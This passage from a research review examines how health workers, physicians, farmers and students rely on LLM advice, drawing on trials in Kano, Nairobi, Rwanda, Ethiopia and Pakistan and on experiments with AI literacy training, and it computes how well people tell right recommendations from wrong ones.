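| Physicians' judgement of the plan | Before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Not completely appropriate | 64% | −0.9 points |
| A diagnosis is missing | 43% | 0 |
| A medicine is missing | 38% | −2.5 points |
| A medicine is wrong or unnecessary | 21% | +0.4 points |
| Care instructions are missing | 41% | −2.2 points |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 |

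Only the changes in missing medicines, missing instructions and unhelpful tests were statistically significant. In about half of the cases, the physician thought the two plans would do equal harm. In the rest, the physician judged the revised plan less harmful only slightly more often than the original. The share of plans with the most serious expected harm fell from 3% to about 2%, which could matter more than all the other changes in the table but could also be due to chance.

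### How well the workers filtered the feedback

Abaluck and colleagues used a newer LLM, GPT-5, to list every change the feedback recommended. GPT-5 also judged whether each change would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's, and whether the worker had made it. The feedback recommended 3.8 changes per patient. About 2.0 of them would have moved the plan towards the physician's, 1.3 would have moved it away, and the rest had no clear direction.

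If a move towards the physician's plan counts as right advice and a move away counts as wrong advice, the workers' discernment was

D = (0.739 ÷ 1.980) − (0.444 ÷ 1.324) = 0.373 − 0.335 = 0.04

They followed 37% of the right recommendations and 34% of the wrong ones. The score was higher, at 0.14, in the experiments Berger and colleagues pooled.

The same calculation for each kind of recommendation gives a more varied picture. The scores come from the unrounded rates.

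| Recommendation about | Right, per patient | Share followed | Wrong, per patient | Share followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.488 | 52% | 0.429 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.369 | 48% | 0.486 | 45% | 0.03 |
| Advice to the patient | 0.362 | 34% | 0.157 | 11% | 0.22 |
| History and examination | 0.733 | 24% | 0.219 | 23% | 0.01 |
| All recommendations | 1.980 | 37% | 1.324 | 34% | 0.04 |

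The workers had some ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones about medicines or advice to the patient, but almost none for tests. A rough calculation that treats every recommendation as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.04 for the overall score and 0.08 to 0.09 for prescriptions, tests and advice. The real margins are wider, because the same 21 workers made all the decisions.

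The overall score is lower than the scores for prescriptions and advice partly because the right and wrong recommendations differed in type. Many of the right ones were about the patient's history or examination, which workers seldom acted on, while many of the wrong ones were about tests, which they acted on nearly half the time. If the right and wrong recommendations had the same mix of types, the score would be about 0.10. Workers may also have followed more of the suggestions about history and examination than the figures show, because a worker who asked an extra question but wrote down nothing new would appear to have ignored the suggestion.

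The workers' choices were better than a simple rule for some kinds of recommendation but not for others. The next table gives the number of right recommendations the workers followed minus the number of wrong ones they followed, per 100 patients.

| Recommendation about | Follow all | What the workers did | Follow none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | +6 | +10 | 0 |
| Laboratory tests | −12 | −4 | 0 |
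| Advice to the patient | +21 | +10 | 0 |

For prescriptions, the workers did better using their own judgement than they would have by accepting all of the LLM's recommendations or ignoring them all. They would have done better to accept every recommendation about what to advise the patient, and to ignore those about tests. This comparison assumes that all the recommendations matter equally, which they don't, but it shows why one general instruction to be careful could not suit all three kinds.

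Physicians filtered LLM answers better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They switched to the LLM's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and about 35% of the time when the reverse was true, for a discernment score of 0.29. They were answering set questions, which is easier to do carefully than revising a plan with a patient in the room.

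The physicians' results also bear on tools that show a source with each answer, such as the MahaVISTAAR chatbot in India. When the physicians thought a cited source supported the LLM's answer, they accepted 77% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Otherwise, they accepted 34% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones. A supportive citation therefore worked a little like the banker's name in the German savings bank, making people readier to accept both right and wrong advice. It was still a useful clue, because the overall rates imply that about 70% of the right answers had a source the physician found supportive, compared with about 48% of the wrong ones. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

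### Is the physician's plan the right standard?

The discernment scores for Kano depend on the accuracy of the physicians' plans. Physicians miss things too, although they have much more training than community health extension workers. Abaluck and colleagues offered laboratory tests to patients with relevant symptoms, whatever the physician had ordered. The tests found 49 patients with anaemia, and the physicians had ordered an anaemia test for only 4 of them. The physicians had also ordered a urine test for only 3 of the 15 patients whose results indicated a urinary tract infection. If the LLM suggested an anaemia test for one of the other 45 anaemic patients, the scoring would count good advice as wrong.

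This probably didn't happen often. After the feedback, workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, and only one was positive. About 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it, so 27 random patients would have included about three. One of the 15 extra urine tests was positive. The numbers are small, and a test costs about 50 cents, so the extra testing may still have been worthwhile. But the laboratory results support the physicians' view that the LLM was poor at choosing whom to test.

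For malaria, by contrast, workers had planned to test more than half of the patients, even though it was the dry season and fewer than 3% had the disease. After the feedback they ordered 30 fewer tests, and almost all of the dropped tests with a known result were negative. One patient whose test was dropped did have malaria. The LLM's advice was to confirm a positive test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The advice was sound, and the worker seems to have tried to act on it, so neither over-reliance nor under-reliance describes the mistake well.

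Physicians who saw the patients also disagreed with doctors who only read about them. Three academic doctors with postgraduate training in family and community medicine reviewed 59 of the cases. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by 16 percentage points. By the treating physicians' assessment of the same cases, the share with errors fell by 4 points, which could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues chose cases where expected harm was high or changed a lot, so the size of the improvement would not apply to ordinary patients.

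High blood pressure seems to explain much of the disagreement. The LLM often recommended doing something about it, although its instructions were to treat it as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. The academic doctors valued this advice more than the treating physicians did, perhaps because they knew more about the long-term risks. The treating physicians may have known that a patient who came about a painful knee was unlikely to take blood-pressure tablets for years. If the academic doctors are right, some of the advice scored as wrong was right, and the workers' true discernment could be higher or lower than 0.04, depending on whether the workers followed that advice.

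The physician also had different information. Patients described their problem to both the worker and the physician, and may have mentioned a symptom only to the physician. To see how much this mattered, Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the worker's plan together with the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms and examination. Its recommendations about tests improved. Per patient, it made 0.10 more that would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's and 0.07 fewer that would move it further away. Its recommendations about medicines hardly changed. Even with these notes, the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would move the plan away from the physician's.

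GPT-5's labels may also be a little generous. By those labels, the workers followed about 0.10 more right than wrong recommendations about prescriptions per patient. When the researchers counted medicines directly, the number in the worker's plan but not in the physician's rose by 0.05 per patient, while the number in the physician's plan but not in the worker's fell by only 0.01. Dose changes, which a count of medicines misses, may explain part of the gap.

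These problems make the exact scores uncertain. They cast less doubt on the finding that the feedback brought little improvement, because the laboratory results, the physicians' ratings and the comparison of plans all support it.

### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

In the Kano study, no patient received treatment based on the LLM's advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM in real treatment at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private company. Their staff are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and provide much of Kenya's primary care. They do not visit households, but their training is about as long as that of the workers in Kano.

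The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool read the record as the officer typed and showed a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one. The officer could read the LLM's suggestions, copy parts of them into the record or ignore them. Nobody rewarded or penalised officers for their choice.

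The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

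The trial was large, but treatment failure was rare. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for enough patients to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. These results rule out a big change in the number of patients harmed, but the tool may still have prevented a sizeable share of the few failures that would otherwise have occurred.

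Records improved more clearly. Six family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers with the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each. The Kano results are a reason for caution about this kind of evidence, because academic reviewers there also preferred the plans written with an LLM, while physicians who had examined the patients saw little difference. An officer can improve the record by copying in a well-phrased suggestion without treating the patient any differently.

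The trial in Kenya found no significant difference in more specific measures of care: antibiotic use for fever, malaria drugs given without a positive test, and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the LLM cost, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

The same panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so, about 92% in total. Another 40 were neutral, and 42 were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The panel then judged whether each officer was justified in following or setting aside the alert.

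| What the officer did with the alert | Number of alerts | Decisions the panel judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

The panel objected to 15 of the decisions to follow an alert fully and to 214 of the decisions to ignore one. The other 487 objections concerned alerts that the officer followed only in part. In the panel's judgement, officers erred far more often by neglecting good alerts than by accepting bad ones.

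The experts worked from records, however, while the officer had met the patient. An officer may have known that the patient had already tried the recommended drug or was not willing to wait for a test. An alert can also be safe and appropriate without being needed. Some of the 716 decisions the panel rejected were therefore probably sensible, but it is unlikely that most were.

Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda Health, and OpenAI, which makes the LLM, gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. According to the paper, OpenAI had no part in designing the trial or analysing the data. The trial's main result was also unfavourable to the tool.

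### Poor filtering and under-use

Workers in the Kano study seem to have been unable to tell good advice from bad, while officers in the Kenyan trial seem to have been too reluctant to take good advice. Both groups could have been behaving the same way. Suppose a worker follows a random 36% of all recommendations, which is the share the Kano workers followed when the unclear ones are left out.

| Right recommendations out of 100 | Right ones ignored | Wrong ones followed |
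|---|---|---|
| 60 (about the share in Kano) | 38 | 14 |
| 92 (about the share of sound alerts in Kenya) | 59 | 3 |

The worker's discernment is 0 in both rows. In the first, she seems bad at telling right advice from wrong, because she follows many wrong recommendations and ignores many right ones. In the second, she seems to distrust the AI, because there is little wrong advice for her to follow.

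Only 42 of the Kenyan alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, too few to estimate reliably how often officers would follow bad advice or to tell whether they were any better at rejecting it. The Kano workers did under-use the advice, ignoring 63% of the recommendations that would have brought them closer to the physician's judgment.

The difference between 60% and 92% also comes partly from different definitions of good advice. In Kano, a recommendation had to bring the plan closer to what another person had independently decided. In Kenya, a doctor reading the record had to judge it safe and appropriate. Advice to recheck a patient's blood pressure could easily meet the Kenyan standard without meeting the one used in Kano. The Kenyan figure also covers only the most serious alerts, whereas the Kano figure covers every suggestion.

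The remedy depends on which problem is larger. If 92% of alerts are sound, a clinic could reasonably ask officers to follow a red alert or write down why they didn't, much as supervisors in Tanzania and Zambia checked how workers used malaria tests. If only 60% of recommendations are sound, the same rule would lead workers to make many mistakes. In Kano, that rule would have been particularly harmful for laboratory tests, where most recommendations went against the physician's plan.

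### Older models, newer models

Both studies used models much weaker than the newest ones, which would probably give better advice in both places. The Kano study, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, used OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024 version), according to its registry entry. The Kenyan clinics used GPT-4o.

Improving the advice does not make workers better at judging it. Suppose a new model in Kano still made 3.3 clear recommendations per patient, and 90% of them were right. If workers kept following 37% of the right ones and 34% of the wrong ones, they would act on about 1.1 right recommendations and 0.1 wrong ones per patient, and ignore about 1.9 right ones. As models improve, under-reliance becomes a bigger problem than over-reliance, and warnings that were useful with a weaker model could do harm.

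A stronger model also cannot use information the worker has not recorded. The Kano experiment with the physician's notes suggests that missing information explained some of the bad advice about tests. A good model might ask the worker for it, but the workers in Kano rarely acted on suggestions about history and examination, at least as far as their notes show.

Researchers will also need a better standard than one physician's plan. If an AI becomes more accurate than the physician, recommendations that move a worker's plan away from the physician's will often improve it. The discernment formula would then penalise workers for following some of the AI's best advice. Laboratory results and patients' later health avoid this problem, but the Kenyan trial shows that a study needs many patients when few come to harm.

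### Community health workers in Rwanda, Nigeria and India

Several studies have evaluated the quality of LLM advice for community health workers, but they don't yet show how the workers use it. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda and compared answers from five LLMs with those from local clinicians.

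In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) used the results of that comparison to plan a larger study. They estimated that general practitioners would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o and 92% for Gemini-2. A written question usually contains the information needed to answer it, but a health worker's notes on a patient may not. This could be one reason why LLM advice looked so much weaker in the Kano clinics.

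For the newer Rwandan study, Menon and colleagues planned to have 100 community health workers record 800 real consultations. Software would transcribe the recordings and translate them into English, and GPT-4 would decide whether to refer each patient to a health centre. The workers would never see its answer. Panels of three general practitioners would judge whether the worker and GPT-4 had each made the right decision.

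This design can show how much workers could gain from relying on the LLM, but it cannot measure reliance itself. Suppose workers make the right referral decision 73% of the time and the LLM 91% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The LLM would be right and the worker wrong in about 25% of cases, and the reverse would be true in about 7%. When they disagreed, the LLM would be right nearly four times out of five. A worker who always followed the LLM would be right 91% of the time, and one who chose at random whenever they disagreed would be right 82% of the time. There is less to gain if workers and the LLM tend to make mistakes about the same patients. Menon and colleagues expected results in late 2025, but none appear to be public as of December 2026.

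*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in Nigeria in which 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers answered patients' questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the answers, and those written with ChatGPT scored higher for accuracy, completeness, trustworthiness and empathy. Patients benefit if the answers are right, but an average improvement can hide cases in which a worker passed on a mistake, and a warmer, more convincing answer makes it harder for the patient to notice one.

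A Nigerian trial of a telephone assistant could provide more direct evidence. In *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025), the health charity PATH describes a free number that community health extension workers in Kano and Oyo states can call from a basic phone to ask about diagnosis or treatment. An LLM answers aloud. The trial was to start in June 2025 and include 100 workers and about 3,000 patients.

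Medical experts check the transcripts on the same day. If they find a dangerous answer, one of them calls the worker with the correct information, and the team tries to reach the patient. The researchers therefore have a judgement of whether each piece of advice was right, which most studies of adoption lack. If they also recorded what the worker did before the call, they could calculate discernment for real consultations. The trial's results do not appear to be public yet either.

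Calling a number also differs from receiving automatic feedback. A worker who calls has already noticed that she needs help, so she may be readier to follow the answer. But she gets no help with mistakes she doesn't suspect, whereas the systems in Kano and Nairobi commented on every plan.

In India, the main concern has been too much trust in AI. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) cites a pre-LLM study in which village health activists, known as ASHAs, knew little about AI and often treated its output as infallible. In another study it cites, even simple pictures explaining an AI's predictions were widely misinterpreted. Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* that workers also had reason to welcome AI because it gave their advice more authority with patients, even when the workers could not follow the AI's explanation.

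17 of 19 Kano workers also said they trusted the LLM's advice, but the workers followed only a third of its recommendations. Interviews in which workers call AI infallible are therefore weak evidence that they will do whatever it recommends. The Kano workers had more training than ASHAs and had been warned that the LLM could be wrong, so ASHAs might well defer to it more.

### The FarmerChat trials

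FarmerChat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green, is the best-known AI adviser in agricultural extension. Digital Green first developed it for government extension agents, according to Agrilinks' *Leaping Gender Gaps*. More than a million farmers now also use it directly, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. Two large randomized trials are under way, with no published results yet.

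Abate and colleagues (2025) registered the Kenyan trial in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. The trial covers 600 villages in Nakuru County and about 3,000 farmers. In half of the villages, staff help farmers install the app and give them some advice on how to ask it questions. Half of the villages with the app and half of those without it also see a short video about a local farmer, meant to encourage people to try new things. The researchers will measure farmers' use of extension, their knowledge, whether they adopt recommended practices and how much control they have over decisions. They will also measure production, income and food security. The trial is due to end in March 2027.

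The researchers added two smaller experiments in April 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials. In 100 of the villages with the app, Digital Green will introduce it to more people. In another 100, users will meet to share their experiences and give Digital Green feedback. If a farmer has tried the app's advice and it failed, these meetings could help others notice that the answer was wrong. The meetings could also spread a false suspicion, as rumours about urea did in Tanzania.

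The Ethiopian trial is closer to the subject of extension workers. Its registration, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), covers 317 kebeles in the Oromia region, with one extension agent and about eight farming households from each. The researchers randomly assigned the kebeles to three groups:

- In 105, nobody receives help with FarmerChat.
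- In 106, extension agents learn to use it.
- In 106, agents learn to use it and also introduce it to farmers who have mobile phones.

Comparing the first two groups will show whether an agent's access to AI changes what farmers know and do. Comparing the last two will show what happens when farmers can also ask the AI questions themselves. Those farmers could check the agent's advice and the app's advice against each other. The trial is due to end in January 2028.

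Both trials will measure adoption well, but they may reveal little about calibrated reliance. Neither registration lists the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, or what people do with the wrong ones, as an outcome. The Ethiopian trial is large enough to detect a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in the use of chemical fertiliser, from 45%, but it could detect a change in farm revenue only if the change was about 21% or more. Revenue also excludes spending on inputs. If FarmerChat persuaded farmers to buy fertiliser that didn't pay for itself, as happened with the official dose in Busia, the trial could easily record higher adoption without detecting that the farmers had lost money.

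Surveys of users cannot fill the gap. 60 Decibels, a company that surveys customers of social enterprises, reports that 99% of the FarmerChat users it interviewed in Kenya found the recommendations trustworthy, and that 7 in 10 had applied one in the last 30 days. That much trust is appropriate only if the chatbot is almost always right, which the survey did not test. Rural 21 reports early signs that farmers trust FarmerChat more when its advice matches their own experience and what other advisers have told them. Experience is a sensible check on advice about a familiar crop, but it is less useful when the chatbot corrects a common mistake, which is when the advice could help most.

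A smaller Kenyan pilot will test AI with "agripreneurs", local entrepreneurs who work between companies and the farmers they serve. J-PAL's page *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a plan to randomly assign them to carry on as usual or to use a digital system that includes advice from an LLM. The pilot runs from February 2026 to January 2027. One partner, OCP Kenya, is part of a group that makes fertiliser, so it will matter whether the advice ever recommends buying less fertiliser.

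The Ethiopian researchers plan to use data from the app as well as household surveys. If the data include the chatbot's answers, agronomists could judge whether a sample of them were right for the local soil and season, and interviewers could ask the agents and farmers what they did next. The researchers could then calculate how often people followed right and wrong answers, both in the group where only agents have the app and in the group where farmers have it too.

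## What teaching people about AI's limits achieves

Researchers warned the health workers in Kano that the LLM's feedback could be wrong, and the workers still followed its wrong recommendations almost as often as its right ones. Every worker received the warning, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

A course on AI's limits can change how much people know about AI, how willing they are to use it, and their discernment, which is how well they tell its right advice from its wrong advice. A quiz can measure knowledge, and the share of all AI advice that people follow indicates willingness. A course can raise quiz scores and make people more cautious without improving discernment. To test whether discernment improved, researchers need to include an untrained comparison group and give both groups some right advice and some wrong advice. Few studies have done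 both.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half, chosen at random, had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

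Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The average difference of 14 points understates the difference on the flawed cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, they must have differed by about 28 points on the other three. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. But the trial cannot show how much the training helped, because every physician received it, and untrained physicians might have lost 30 points on average or the same 14.

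In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from any source would have this effect and that uniform scepticism is the wrong remedy. The trial cannot rule out their first point, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

Some of the 14-point difference may also come from a lack of good advice rather than harm from wrong advice. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases. A physician in the other group who rejected every error would still have had to solve three cases without good advice, and would probably have scored lower. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same researchers, gives an idea of how much lower. In that trial, 58 trained physicians completed similar cases using conventional resources, either with or without an LLM. Those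 with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, in about the same time per case.

If physicians score 43% without an LLM and 85% with good advice from one, those who rejected every error would still lose 42 points on each of the three flawed cases, or 21 points on average over all six. That is more than the 14 points actually lost. The size of the loss is therefore a poor measure of automation bias, though this doesn't show that the physicians rejected the errors, because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty.

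*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which one group saw no AI explanations. Misleading explanations made students less accurate than having none, so wrong advice can do harm, at least to beginners. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

The earlier Pakistani trial supports the second part of the reply, about uniform scepticism. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who were using it, so they would have scored higher by submitting its answers unchanged. The scoring rewarded a full written account of the evidence and next steps, so part of the gap may reflect thoroughness. Still, a course that made these physicians doubt everything the LLM wrote would probably have lowered their scores.

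### A traffic light for each case

In 2026 the group tried giving trained physicians more information about the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked with six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained deliberate errors. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families, shown with a red, amber or green light. Physicians given this extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

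Each of the three trials varied something different, and none of them varied training.

| Physicians | What the researchers varied | Effect on the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | Access to an LLM | +27.5 |
| 44 | Errors in three of the LLM's six recommendations | −14.0 |
| 72 | An accuracy figure plus a rating for each case | +7.6 |

The third trial added both a general accuracy figure and a traffic light, so it doesn't show which one helped. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can change how much advice physicians accept but can't help them identify which recommendations are wrong. The traffic light can help them do that, and it probably accounts for most of the gain. The score also combines all six cases, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the errors, accepted more of the sound recommendations, or both.

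The traffic light may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so three other LLMs had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other LLMs may share it, and the physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

### When researchers randomize the teaching

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text. The longer text also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The students then solved eight mathematical puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

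| | Brief introduction | Text on how AI works and fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 56% | 49% |
| All recommendations followed | 68% | 56% |
| Discernment | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The text made students less willing to use ChatGPT's answers, and most of the recommendations they stopped following were correct. The drop in correct recommendations followed was statistically significant, while the drop in incorrect ones was not. The apparent decline in students' ability to tell good advice from bad could easily be chance, because the analysis covers only 36 students. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had read the text in under 30 seconds, which may have left a more motivated group. But there is no sign of the improvement the text was meant to produce.

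Slowing down didn't solve the problem either, because students who took longer over recommendations followed fewer of them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

The students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times. Health workers face the same difficulty when a patient tests negative for malaria, and some malaria courses taught them what else to do for that patient. A health worker who doubts a chatbot's dose likewise needs somewhere to look up the correct one.

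Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on an AI's wrong advice after reading that it performs worse on data unlike its training data. Users may be able to recognise when that warning applies. Puppart and Aru also cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work that literacy teaching has succeeded only for people with certain characteristics.

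Simply telling people to distrust AI has worked less well. TRR 318, a German research centre, summarises experiments in which Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI. Encouraging scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it, even though the AI became less accurate as the task went on.

Reading about AI can also make people use it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a study plan, describes an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who had read about AI handed over decisions to it at a rate 14.1 percentage points higher than people who had not. The AI improved results on average, so handing over more decisions was a good change. But a test with mostly good advice cannot show how people would handle bad advice, as the plan points out, so a course that only made everyone more trusting would pass it.

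### Practice with a chatbot

A longer course with practice might do more than a text. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students discussed common faults in LLM answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with an LLM. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the LLM needed. Extension workers can leave out such information too, for example by asking why maize leaves are yellow without mentioning the crop's age or recent rain.

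| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The students who attended the workshop rejected more of the bad prompts without rejecting many more of the good ones. They were also better at judging whether the LLM's answers were correct. A good course should produce this pattern, but the evidence is fairly weak. Their ability to tell good prompts from bad, measured as d′, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the students who didn't attend, and this difference could be due to chance. The school's timetable decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed beforehand, and 27 of the students who took the workshop were absent for the test. The test took place only two days after the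 workshop, so it can't show whether the habits last.

Some courses teach people about a single weakness, such as sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sycophancy matters for tools like the one in Kano, where the LLM read the worker's plan before commenting on it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether people could learn to counter it. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final one. Partway through, everyone watched a video that warned them about sycophancy. About half, chosen at random, then learned specific remedies, such as keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism. The others learned general tips for writing clear prompts.

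The specific training made GPT-4o less likely to repeat a wrong item in the same position the user gave it. But GPT-4o carried over just as many wrong items overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. People who started with more wrong items also received worse advice. If this holds for health workers, those who know least about a disease would get the least help from the LLM. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that the systems themselves need to change.

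### Playing the part of an LLM

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people about AI by having them act out its training. In a game of about 15 minutes, they predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated model answers and chose the response that would earn a higher reward. The game also explained how LLMs come to produce biased or manipulative text. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to extract money for no stated purpose, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

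The game raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire from 51.4 to 55.2. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The odds that the chatbot persuaded someone were 42% lower after the game, but the persuasion rate fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to build general resistance and doesn't help people tell honest persuasion from manipulation.

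The paper does report some signs of discernment. Among the people who paid, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the manipulative chatbot. However, the game also affected who paid, so this comparison is no longer random, and no real money changed hands. It is also unclear whether giving to the charity was "right" and refusing was "wrong". The experiment did not test advice on questions that have a better and a worse answer, such as whether a farmer should plant early.

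People's scores on the literacy questionnaire also did not predict whether the chatbot persuaded them, so the questionnaire did not measure whatever made the players harder to persuade.

Training people to spot specific flaws has worked better with pictures. According to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), several courses have helped people tell AI-generated images from real ones, though they often made people more suspicious of real images too. The paper also describes a Facebook campaign with tips for spotting false news, which improved discernment in the United States by 26.5%, but the effect faded. A wrong drug dose looks much like a right one, so a health worker may have no visible flaw to look for, such as the badly drawn hands in some AI-generated images.

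### A trial that measures the right outcome

A Chinese trial comes closest to measuring whether teaching improves calibrated reliance, but it has no public results yet. Xiong (2026) registered the trial, *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, with 480 students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing. Over four weekly sessions on career decisions, half of the classes used an LLM and half did not. A random half of each group also worked through prompts to define the decision, review the evidence, compare alternatives, weigh criteria and update their choice. The prompts became shorter each week until only a final cue remained.

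Afterwards, the students who had used the LLM all judged the same ten pieces of AI advice without the prompts. Some pieces were right, and others contained a factual error, overlooked a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or rested on too little information. To score a point, a student had to respond suitably, reach a sound judgement and give an adequate reason. A student who rejected everything would therefore score badly.

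The trial compares learning with an LLM with and without structured prompts, so it tests whether the prompts help, not whether AI teaching helps in general. Xiong registered it only after it had finished. Of the 120 students in each group, 114 with the prompts and 103 without them took this test. If the students who missed it in the second group were the weaker ones, the prompts will look less useful than they are.

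### What employers check

Most courses are judged by a much easier test. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evidence for AI literacy training for educators rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. It instead examines 214 chatbots that 87 trained educators built, and more than 17,000 messages from the people testing and using them.

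Self-reports are a particularly weak guide to what such teaching achieves. In the French workshop study, students' views of their own AI skills and thinking habits did not predict how they used the LLM or how well they did. The Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed about using ChatGPT wisely, but then rejected more of its right answers. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did. That is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to judge a course by how its graduates rate it.

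As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They had to consider what their staff already knew and where they would use the system. The Act did not specify a test, so an employer could offer a course without learning whether it changed anyone's decisions. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so employers should check the current wording of the duty in Article 4.

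An employer could test discernment cheaply. For example, a clinic could collect 20 real chatbot answers, have a doctor mark which are wrong, and ask workers before and after a course what they would do with each answer. Some workers should take the test twice without the course, because people may improve through practice alone.

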